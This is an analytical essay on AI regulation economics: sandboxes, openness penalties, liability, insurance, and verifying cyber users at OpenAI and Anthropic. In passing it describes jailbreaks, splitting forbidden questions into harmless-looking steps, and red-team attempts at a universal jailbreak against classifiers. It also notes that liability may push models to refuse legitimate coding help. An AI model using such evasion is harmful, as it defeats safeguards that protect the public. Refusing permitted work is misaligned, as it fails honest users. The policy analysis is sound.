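### Limits that widen as evidence arrives

A regulator can start with a tight limit and relax it later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies how to do this when a company is developing a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and at first neither the company nor the regulator knows which. The company raises the technology's level, which might be the number of people with access, in steps that nobody can undo. Both sides learn as the level rises, but the company learns more and is more willing to take risks. The regulator can tax or subsidize each step and revise its policy as its own evidence arrives.

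In the November 2025 version of the paper, the best policy is an adaptive sandbox, in which the company pays no additional tax for going further until it reaches a hard limit. That limit is the level at which the regulator would stop if it ran the project itself with only its own evidence. The limit rises when the evidence is encouraging and falls when it is not.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call this policy robust because no other policy gives the regulator a better worst-case outcome across everything the company might learn and any appetite for risk it might have.

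With no tax below the limit, the company stops early only if it has learned something discouraging. The regulator is more cautious, so it would also want to stop if it saw the same evidence. A subsidy could keep the company going after bad news. According to Koh and Sanguanmoo, this may explain some failures of real sandboxes, where regulators ended up promoting the products they were supposed to test.

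A hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that its model is safe, and runs a trial that would expose a dangerous model one time in three. If nothing goes wrong, its confidence rises to 69%. That may be enough for the company to expand, although the regulator would want 95%. This kind of optimism is more likely when disasters are rare, because each month without one is weak evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit the worst outcome can be arbitrarily bad if the possible harm grows much faster than the possible benefit. A constant tax on each step does not prevent this, because a company that becomes more confident will eventually decide that going further is worth the tax.

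The argument about stopping early assumes that the developer also loses something if the technology proves harmful. A developer that bears almost none of the harm from misuse would always go to the limit. The limit would still constrain it, but the regulator would gain nothing from the developer's private knowledge.

Like other gradual policies, the sandbox suits hosted models better than published weights. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare it to drug trials, in which a company tests a drug on more people in each phase. They do not say where the limit should be for AI, and they accept that regulators can set it too tightly or too loosely. They also cite an estimate that companies in the UK's financial sandbox raised 15% more capital. But Allen (2025) finds in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that the existing evidence shows that participating companies benefit, but not whether their inventions help anyone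 else.

### A penalty and an openness threshold

Some laws encourage openness instead of limiting it. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation requirements. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyze rules of this kind. In their model, a regulator sets a threshold *θ* on a scale from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open), and a penalty *p* for any model below it. A developer then decides how open to make its model, and a second company adapts the model to a particular field. The developer meets the threshold, rather than keeping the model closed, if

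*p* ≥ *θK*,

where *K* is what it would lose by making the model fully open. This loss consists of the revenue it gives up and the cost of preparing the release, minus the gain in reputation and the savings on hosting.

Suppose *K* is $60 million and the threshold is 0.5. The developer will then meet the threshold only if the penalty is at least $30 million. If the penalty is $20 million, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. Raising the threshold would not change that, and raising the penalty to $25 million would only cost the developer another $5 million. If the penalty is $40 million, the developer meets the threshold, and a higher penalty alone would have no effect. Raising the threshold would make the model more open, up to about 0.67, above which the developer would rather pay. If the penalty and the threshold are both too high, the developer may withdraw the model from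 the market.

The penalty needed to change the decision depends on how capable the model is. A capable model earns more when it is closed, so *K* is larger. For weaker models, the rule can make both companies better off, because the second company improves the model enough to increase their combined earnings.

Qiu and colleagues leave misuse out of their model and generally treat openness as beneficial. For a hazardous AI model, a regulator would have to reverse the rule and penalize developers that exceed a ceiling on openness. Suppose a developer would gain $60 million from full release, perhaps by weakening a competitor, and this gain rises evenly with openness. A ceiling of 0.4, where 1 is full release, would cost the developer $36 million, so it would comply only if the penalty were at least that large. A ceiling of zero would require a penalty of at least $60 million. A Pigouvian tax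 would be based on the harm the AI model does, but this penalty has to be based on what the developer would gain by exceeding the ceiling.

### Combining prices and limits

A regulator can also combine limits and prices. Weitzman's example is fish from a large lake and a small pond, where the best policy may be a quota for one and a price for the other. For AI, this might mean a strict limit on help with pathogens and a charge for sending messages in bulk.

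The fee itself can rise with total use. In the example of 10 million hours, let the fee follow the harm from another hour. When that harm rises with use, the fee is $30 at 10 million hours and $12 higher for each additional million. If an hour turns out to be worth $8 more than expected, use grows by half a million hours and the fee reaches $36. This table compares the average yearly result with that of a fixed limit:

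| Policy | Harm per hour is constant | Harm per hour rises with use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of $30 | +$8 million | −$16 million |
| Fee that follows the harm | +$8 million | +$2 million |

Kang credits the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell with the general point that a sufficiently detailed price schedule can do better than a limit. But to set such a schedule, the regulator has to know how harm changes with use, and it often doesn't.

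Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2020), in *Quantities with Prices*, study a similar arrangement for pollution permits, in which the government issues more permits when their price is high and fewer when it is low. They find this more efficient than a fixed cap or a tax when the cost of compliance is uncertain. The arrangement can also tighten the limit automatically when demand falls. Under a fixed cap, if one factory pollutes less, other factories can use the permits it no longer needs. If the supply responds to price, the lower demand reduces the price and the government issues fewer permits.

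Tradable permits would be a poor way to control misuse, because a ransomware gang could outbid a volunteer who maintains free software. *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes tradable limits to make AI more efficient, and the buyer's intentions matter much less for that purpose. Some climate proposals let companies buy extra permits at a fixed price once the cap is reached. For a dangerous capability, that would let the most determined attackers pay to exceed the limit.

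A fixed entry fee avoids this problem because the company pays the same amount however far it goes, so the fee does not affect when it stops. An earlier version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper, in which the regulator also values tax revenue, combines such a fee with a hard limit. The fee equals what the company initially expects to gain by going up to the limit.

More complicated rules also cost more to run. In the example where harm rises with use, the rising fee is worth only $2 million a year more than a simple limit, and a regulator could easily spend that on measuring use and estimating harm. Faivre and Cen list measurement among the main difficulties of taxing AI, and Kang cites earlier research suggesting that limits are cheaper to enforce because violations are easier to detect.

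Rules that adjust automatically need a trigger that people cannot easily manipulate. Suppose a regulator halves everyone's permitted rate of use whenever providers report more than 20 serious attacks in three months. Providers would then have a reason to report fewer attacks, so the regulator would have to pay someone else to count them.

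## Can liability work when the damage exceeds the developer's assets?

Taxes and limits require a regulator to estimate harm before it happens. A court can measure the damage afterward and make whoever is responsible pay. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2000) calls such precautions cost-justified. For example, the developer would spend $1 million on a filter that prevents $3 million of expected fraud, but not on one that prevents $500,000.

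Courts mainly use two rules. Strict liability makes a developer pay whenever its model causes harm, however careful it was. Negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. In theory, either rule leads developers to take the right precautions if they can pay the damages.

A large developer could pay for the $50 million of yearly harm in the running example. But COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and even a company with $1 trillion of assets could pay only a sixteenth of that.

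### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it might owe. Shavell analyzed the consequences in *The judgment proof problem* (1986). Let *x* be what a company spends on safety, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident does. Society wants the company to minimize

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

But a company whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* cannot lose more than *y*, so under strict liability it minimizes

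*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

Suppose a $200 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 billion harm from 2% to 1%. That prevents $1 billion of expected harm, five times what the safeguard costs. But a company with $5 billion of assets can't lose more than $5 billion, so the safeguard would save it only 1% of that, or $50 million, and it declines. It would need more than $20 billion of assets for the safeguard to save it more than it costs.

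The shortfall is smaller if the company can vary its spending. If doubling the safety budget always halves the chance of an accident, the company's best budget is proportional to the square root of the amount it stands to lose. A company whose assets cover 5% of the damage therefore spends about 22% of what it would spend if it could pay for all of it.

The company is also too willing to release the model. Without the safeguard, releasing it causes $2 billion of expected harm, but the company expects to lose only $100 million, so it will release the model for any profit above that. It can reduce its exposure further by putting the model in a subsidiary with few assets. A tax on realized harm has the same weakness, since a government can't collect $100 billion from a company that has $5 billion.

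### Does negligence work better than strict liability?

Negligence can give a judgment-proof company a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because taking reasonable care removes its whole liability. In the example, the safeguard saves the company $50 million under strict liability, but $100 million under negligence if a court would treat the safeguard as reasonable care. A company then needs only $10 billion of assets for the safeguard to be worthwhile.

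In another example, from Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a developer with $5 billion of assets chooses among three safety programs to prevent a $200 billion disaster. The last two columns here show what each program would cost the developer, including the damages it expects to pay.

| Safety program | Price | Chance of disaster | Cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, if courts require the advanced program |
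|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but the developer chooses the basic one under strict liability and the advanced one if courts require it. If courts required the comprehensive program, the developer would go back to the basic one and accept the risk of a lawsuit, so courts would get more safety by requiring the advanced program. Negligence would not encourage the comprehensive program, contrary to what Ramakrishnan thinks, because a developer that expects to lose at most $100 million will not spend $200 million to avoid that loss.

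He adds that a negligence rule strengthens the position of a company's lawyers, because they can tell its leaders that good testing might save the company from bankruptcy, which they can't say under strict liability.

Not all economists agree that negligence works better than strict liability. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan analyze two problems together, injurers who cannot pay and injurers who escape being sued, and find that negligence may then produce less care than strict liability.

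### Why misuse is hard to bring to court

With misuse, a criminal stands between the developer and the victim. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer might argue that the user broke the chain of causation by tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking it). The developer would then have to prove who the user was and that he jailbroke the model, and possibly that its safeguards were good enough. A hosting provider may have records that settle these points. When someone runs downloaded weights at home, neither side has such records, and the victim may not be able to show which model the user ran.

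Substitutes make causation harder to prove. In the running example with substitutes, malicious users would do four-fifths of the damage even without the release. If that means four in five attacks would have happened anyway, there is only a one-in-five chance that the release caused any particular attack. A victim usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, so the developer might pay nothing, although its release added $10 million of harm a year.

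If victims could trace only one disaster in ten to its source, the $200 million safeguard would save a company with $5 billion in assets just $5 million in expected damages. Courts could multiply damages by ten to make up for the disasters that go untraced, but the company would have no money left to pay the extra amount.

Victims also can't collect damages from some publishers of model weights. A volunteer may have few assets, and an American victim may be unable to collect from a company whose assets are in China. Chinese law may not help either. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG reports that Chinese courts now require proof of fault in cases about generative AI. In a January 2026 case that Liang describes, a chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus and promised him ¥100,000 if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim.

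### The law in late 2026

Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue) that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. By mid-2026, no state court had clearly decided whether software is a service or a product. If it is a product, the rules on defective goods, which partly impose strict liability, would apply.

Most of the early lawsuits allege that chatbots encouraged suicide, so they provide little evidence about misuse against strangers. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle five of them. Ramakrishnan does not expect courts to make developers strictly liable for misuse. Strict liability traditionally covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, but courts have generally refused to extend it to sellers of dangerous products, such as guns, that others misuse.

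New statutes have changed this only a little. A California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but do not make them strictly liable. A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue developers under rules modeled on product liability. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes.

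The European Union has gone further for products. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and covers software, including AI. Victims must prove a defect but not fault, and a producer's liability is not reduced if somebody else's act contributed to the damage. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

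### Combining liability with a head start

A court can also hold the defender liable. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both use AI to search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Giving the bank access to the AI before the attacker gives it time to make repairs, and the bank's liability for breaches determines how hard it works during that time.

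More liability makes the bank repair more. But an attacker who expects the flaws to disappear soon will hurry, which undoes part of the benefit, so Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the damage can be best. Suppose a breach costs $100 million and has these chances of happening:

| | Bank spends $4 million on repairs | Bank spends $9 million on repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker does not hurry | 20% | 12% |
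| Attacker hurries | 25% | 17% |

If the bank is liable for half the damage, spending another $5 million would save it only $4 million (8% of $50 million), so it keeps its total spending at $4 million. If it is liable for all of it, the extra $5 million would save it $8 million, so it spends $9 million in total, and the attacker hurries. Repairs and expected damage then cost $26 million in total, compared with $24 million under half liability.

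A longer window weakens this objection, because the attacker can't hurry before he has the model. Suppose that after a long window the chance of a breach is 12% if the bank spends $4 million and 4% if it spends $9 million. The total cost is now $13 million under full liability and $16 million under half liability. In Gans's main case, full liability is best if the window is long enough.

But a window also delays everyone else's access. Suppose the long window reduces the value of access to other people by a fifth, and that withholding the model would prevent all the harm. If access is worth less than about $16 million, withholding is best. Between $16 million and $55 million, the long window with full liability is best, and above that, immediate release with half liability is best. Gans also concludes that the case for a shorter window and weaker liability grows stronger as broad access becomes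 more valuable. He finds that staged access is best in more situations when AI makes both sides search faster, though the window need not be longer.

Gans's results hold when the bank's software starts with little exposure to attack. His bank is also much easier to sue than an anonymous publisher of weights. If the bank could pay only half the damage, it would behave as though it were legally liable for only half. This would do no harm in the short-window example but would be harmful in the long-window one.

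### Liability when one risk is extreme

Chen and Hua (2026), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents but may also carry a risk of harm so extreme that no company could pay for it. They find that setting damages for ordinary accidents above the actual harm can raise welfare, even if it discourages research, because it deters companies from giving the AI too much autonomy.

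The same reasoning applies to misuse. Suppose a release does $10 million of ordinary harm through fraud and has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $110 million, but a developer with $5 billion of assets expects to pay only $15 million. Raising the damages for fraud to $105 million would raise its expected payment to the full $110 million.

The developer would then release the model only if it was worth at least $110 million, but would still have too little incentive to reduce the risk of disaster. Research that halved the chance of the disaster would save society $50 million but the developer only $2.5 million, since the damages for fraud would stay the same. Chen and Hua therefore conclude that liability alone cannot achieve the best result when research targets the extreme risk, and that regulation limiting the risk can do better.

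In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes that when a model does a small amount of harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, the court should add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an attack does $5 million of damage, and one attack in 10,000 of this kind would do $100 billion. The court would add $10 million, which the developer can afford.

Weil's proposal gives developers a reason to prevent the kinds of failure that lead to catastrophes, but only if there are near misses to learn from. A pathogen might cause a catastrophe without an earlier near miss. Courts would also have to guess at probabilities such as one in 10,000. And US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, so the proposal would require a change in the law.

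### Insurance, pools and minimum assets

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for harm in advance. For $100 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $2 billion without the $200 million safeguard and $1 billion with it, so the company in the first example would buy the safeguard. If it could not afford even the lower premium, it would have to cancel the release or find a safer way to do it.

Liability insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company gains little from it. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of damage. About 70% of his premium for full cover would go toward damages he would never have to pay himself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence from environmental law that companies respond to this incentive, and that compulsory insurance can improve results.

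Insurance works badly if the insurer cannot check how careful the company is. The premium would then be the same whether or not the company bought the safeguard, so the company would lose even the $50 million incentive it had when uninsured.

The insurer also has to be able to pay. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue supports strict liability only where the remaining risk is insurable and accidents happen independently of each other. Individual frauds may meet these conditions, but a pandemic would produce millions of claims at once.

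Major insurers are trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, which Guerreiro and colleagues see as a sign of uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions. A rule requiring insurance against these liabilities would amount to a ban if no insurer sold it.

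Companies can also pool their assets, as the owners of US nuclear reactors do. Each reactor's owner buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors share the excess, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage.

Suppose ten developers with $5 billion each formed a similar pool. The safeguard would save the pool 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so the other nine would insist that the tenth install it. The pool would still cover only half of a $100 billion disaster. Membership would also be harder to enforce. A government can make every reactor owner join because it licenses the reactors, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can republish them.

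Another possibility is to admit only companies with enough assets to pay for the harm they might do. Shavell (2005) shows that people with such assets will choose the right level of care and activity. But a minimum-asset rule also excludes poorer people whose activity would be worthwhile. In the example, a $20 billion minimum would be enough to get the safeguard installed, but it would shut out almost every university and start-up.

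Shavell assumed that care reduces the chance of an accident. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) finds that when care reduces the size of the harm instead, it can be best to ban judgment-proof people from the activity altogether. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer would choose the more profitable one, because either amount of damage would bankrupt it.

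### Safety rules set in advance

A regulator that knows about the $200 million safeguard can require it, and the rule works however little money the developer has. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson argued in 1990 that such rules and liability complement each other. When companies are unsure what courts will count as negligent, liability alone can lead them to take too little or too much care. A minimum standard can correct this, and it should be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of lawsuits already gives companies some incentive to take care.

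Rules are also useful because liability can make developers reluctant to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan warns that a victim's lawyer may be able to use a company's own tests to prove that it knew of a risk, which could lead to punitive damages. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, find a similar problem with fines that require proof of harm. In their model, if a regulator will allow a product whose dangers are unknown, a company that investigates them uses resources and risks a fine without benefiting. If the regulator would ban the product when it has no evidence, the company may investigate to avoid the ban, provided the fines leave it some profit. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or independent experts should make sure that developers investigate.

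### Would strict liability end open release?

The Cato Institute quotes the economist Tyler Cowen as saying that holding AI providers fully liable for everything their models produce "would probably bankrupt them". In an 1880 case about a dangerous machine, an English judge answered this kind of objection by saying that if the machine's profits could not pay for the damage it did, the public was better off without it.

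That answer works only if the developer receives most of the benefits as profit. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability makes a developer pay all the costs of a model even if others receive much of the benefit, and that liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market. As with a tax on release, the problem is worst for a developer that gives its weights away. ICLE, a research center on law and economics, objects that developers have limited control over what others do with their models, and that broad liability would hurt open-source work.

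Weil and Shavell reply that governments should subsidize the benefits and keep liability strict. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because a general subsidy does not change what a developer gains from any one decision. If strict liability makes it expensive for a developer to let its model write code that a criminal might use, the developer will make the model refuse, however large the subsidy.

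Weil also argues that negligence law considers only whether a developer took precautions, so a careful developer would not be liable even if it should not have released its model at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing judges who said that carrying on an activity can itself be negligent if the activity is too dangerous. In one case, a cricket club was sued after a ball hit a passerby. The club won, but a British judge said that people should not play on a ground if they cannot do so without substantial risk.

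*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) concedes that liability would make it harder for small companies to enter the market, but argues that the high cost of advanced AI will leave only a few companies in any case. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because a small group can modify and republish a model that someone else paid to train.

The judgment-proof problem suggests that strict liability alone would deter large developers more than small ones. If publishing a model's weights carries a 1% chance of a ruinous lawsuit, a start-up with $2 million expects to lose $20,000, while a company with $100 billion could expect to lose up to $1 billion. Open release might therefore continue, but by publishers with less to lose and less money for testing. Compulsory insurance would prevent that, but it would also stop many of the small publishers that the objection is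 meant to protect.

The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this by covering only the developers of the most advanced models. But open models are only months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so a publisher the bill doesn't cover could soon release weights as dangerous as a covered developer's.

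## Can providers tell harmful users from harmless ones?

If a provider could recognize the ten malicious users in the running example, it could refuse only them. But a request for help breaking into a hospital's network looks much the same whether it comes from a thief or the hospital's own security staff. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a virus that antibodies miss need the answer. Refusing such questions fails the researcher, but answering them lets an attacker split a forbidden question into a series of ordinary ones.

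Screening means sorting users by signals of their intent, which providers can't observe directly. It can support any of the rules discussed so far, since providers can then set different prices or limits for each group.

### What makes a signal informative

A signal is informative if honest users are much more likely than malicious ones to have it. If 95% of each group can pass a check, the provider can't use it to tell the two groups apart.

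For that difference to last, the signal has to cost malicious users more than honest ones. The economist Michael Spence made this point about job applicants in 1973. A degree can tell an employer something about ability even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn. For an AI model, let *b* be what access is worth to an honest user and *g* what it is worth to a malicious one, and let *k*H and *k*M be what the signal costs each of them. The check separates the two groups if

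*k*H ≤ *b* and *k*M > *g*.

A fee fails this test because it costs everyone the same and *g* is usually far larger than *b*. A passport check can pass it. An honest user loses a few minutes. Suppose a swindler hopes to make $300,000 and would regard prison as a loss of $1 million. If showing his passport gives the police a 40% chance of convicting him, his expected loss is $400,000, so he stays away. If he can buy someone else's identity for $500, the check hardly affects him.

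Some honest users also cannot readily get the credentials that would distinguish them from criminals. A volunteer who maintains free software may have no employer to vouch for her and no professional certificate, and earning one might take months. The provider cannot tell her from a criminal who also has no certificate, so even a perfectly run check shuts her out. Making the certificate harder to fake may keep out more criminals, but it often makes it harder for her to get.

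### The base-rate problem

Suppose a provider has one million honest users and ten malicious ones, and a check stops nine of the malicious users but wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. The check rejects about 50,000 honest users, or about 5,600 for each malicious user it stops. The ratio is this high because honest users outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one.

The check is still worthwhile. The rejected honest users lose $200 each, or $10 million, and stopping nine malicious users averts $45 million of harm. But if each malicious user does only $1 million of harm, the check averts $9 million and no longer pays. In general, a check that stops a share *d* of malicious users and rejects a share *f* of honest ones is worthwhile if

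*dmh* > *f*(1 − *m*)*b*.

With *d* at 90%, the provider can justify rejecting up to 22.5% of honest users when *h* is $5 million, but only 4.5% when *h* is $1 million.

Substitutes can reduce *h* this much. In the running example, where substitutes exist, stopping a malicious user averts only $1 million of harm. But if honest users can also switch to another model, a wrongful rejection costs each of them only $20.

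| Who must pass the check | Loss per honest user rejected | Harm averted per malicious user stopped | Net value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $200 | $5 million | +$35 million |
| Everyone | $200 | $1 million | −$1 million |
| Everyone | $20 | $1 million | +$8 million |
| Only people who want risky help | $200 | $1 million | +$8.9 million |

The last row assumes that 10,000 honest users and all ten malicious ones want help with something risky, such as attacking software. Checking only these users would wrongly reject 500 people rather than 50,000. Wybitul proposes a similar system that refuses borderline requests by default and lets users unlock categories of them by proving who they are. He estimates that even a crude version covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that an identity check costs less than $2 per user.

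He argues that where a provider already refuses such requests, offering verification helps honest users and need not reduce safety. Whether it does reduce safety depends on how many malicious users pass. Compared with refusing everyone, the check in the last row gives 9,500 honest users at most $1.9 million of benefit and admits one malicious user. If that user does $5 million of harm, the harm exceeds the benefit unless some of the honest users protect other people. The 1,000 programmers who each prevent $30,000 of damage would be more than enough, since 950 of them would pass and prevent $28.5 million of damage.

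But programmers may be more likely than other people to fail the check. If half of them work independently and cannot produce the right credentials, society loses $15 million of protection, which is more than the $9 million of harm the check prevents.

### Which signals are hard to fake?

| Signal | What it costs an honest user | How a malicious user can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A few sentences | Lie |
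| Identity document | A few minutes, if the document qualifies | Use a stolen or borrowed identity |
| Institutional membership | Little for employees, a great deal for independents | Get hired, or register a firm |
| Record of use | Nothing for established users, a wait for new ones | Behave well until the attack |
| Account security | The price of a security key | Buy a key |

Anyone can invent a purpose, so a stated purpose helps identify harmless users only if the provider can check it. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a small security-testing firm that wants permission for offensive work can submit a client reference or a redacted contract from the past year. The firm also needs to have been registered for at least a year and to employ two testers with certificates in offensive security.

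Such evidence is better proof of competence than of good intentions. A larger firm can qualify by showing that it was recently and publicly credited with finding a software flaw. A skilled criminal could also earn that credit, but he would have to do so in the firm's name and leave a record for investigators.

Account security reveals almost nothing about a user's intent, but it makes it harder for criminals to use a trusted person's account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes identity checks, which connect a person to an account, from security keys, which are small physical devices that hold the login credential and make the account much harder to steal afterward. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders better access than attackers, recommends monitoring trusted users as well, because thieves may take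 over their accounts.

### Monitoring and the threat of exclusion

Providers can check what applicants are able to prove about themselves before granting access, and they can monitor what users then do with the model. Monitoring can catch an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking steps, because the provider can examine many requests together. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days by default, partly for this purpose, but it exempts some organizations.

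Suppose a malicious user would do $5 million of harm a year, and the provider has a 25% chance each month of catching him and closing his account for good. He stays active for about 3.9 months of the first year on average, so he does $1.6 million of harm. But if he can open a new account the same day, closing the old one achieves almost nothing. Identity checks keep him out for longer. If he needs three months to find a new identity, he is active for about four months in every seven and does $2.9 million of harm a year.

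The threat of exclusion can also deter misuse. Let *V* be the value of a user's future access and *q* the chance that the provider catches the misuse. A user who would gain *G* from misusing the model once has a reason to refrain if

*qV* > *G*.

Access worth $200 a year has a present value of $4,000 at a discount rate of 5%. With a 50% chance of detection, the threat of losing access outweighs only gains from misuse below $2,000. For a security firm whose access is worth $1 million a year, the present value is $20 million, so the threat outweighs gains of up to $10 million. It also gives the firm a reason to supervise its employees. Anthropic uses this kind of collective pressure in its two higher access tiers, where an organization that exceeds its user limit on the company's developer platform loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

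Exclusion doesn't deter someone who needs the model only once, such as a person seeking the last missing step in making a pathogen. And a firm excluded by mistake loses the same $20 million as a guilty one.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began screening security professionals with a pilot program called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it described as an "identity and trust-based framework". In April 2026 it announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what a model will do toward verifying who uses it.

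In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two tiers of the program, which is now called Daybreak (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work, such as analyzing malicious software, and Daybreak Red is for more sensitive work, such as testing whether an attack would succeed. On OpenAI's own test of advanced hacking requests, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model available through Red, completed 95.0%.

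Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass a check of their government identity document and register a security key. Organizations must describe their security work and how they intend to use the models. Even after approval for Red, access to the newest specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate decision. According to OpenAI, Blue does not change the safeguards on the recent general models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, so individuals cannot get those safeguards relaxed through the normal application process.

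By September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges on Daybreak's application form that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many applicants it rejects. Posts on OpenAI's forum give examples of mistakes but don't show how common they are, because people who got in easily have little reason to post. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes passing OpenAI's identity check but still being unable to join the program. Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly. OpenAI's staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the program allowed no retries or appeals.

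*Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* describes another user who lost access because a paid plan had lapsed and could not get verified again after resubscribing. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access after correcting an error in its verification process, and asked them to reapply. It now lets some applicants retry, but its support staff still cannot override a decision or reveal the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes it harder for criminals to learn how to pass them, but it also prevents honest applicants from correcting a mistake.

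### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable is for the general public, and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, is for vetted organizations. When Anthropic launched version 5 of both in June 2026, it gave Fable classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. If they flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

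Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The figure resembles the 5% in the running example, but it counts sessions rather than people, and some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful. A mistake also does less harm here, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, although AISI made progress toward one in a short trial.

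In April, when Mythos was still a preview, about 40 organizations had access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 by June. Security professionals can now apply for the current version, Mythos 5.2, through a program with three tiers:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
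| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on a company's systems | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

The US government helps review applications for the highest tier. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic wrote in an earlier description of the program, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly".

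Providers can also limit what users receive, which makes users' intent matter less. Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos to scan their code and list flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with security companies, which use its models on their customers' behalf. A list of flaws could still help a criminal who submitted someone else's code, so the provider has to check who owns the code.

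### The June 2026 export order

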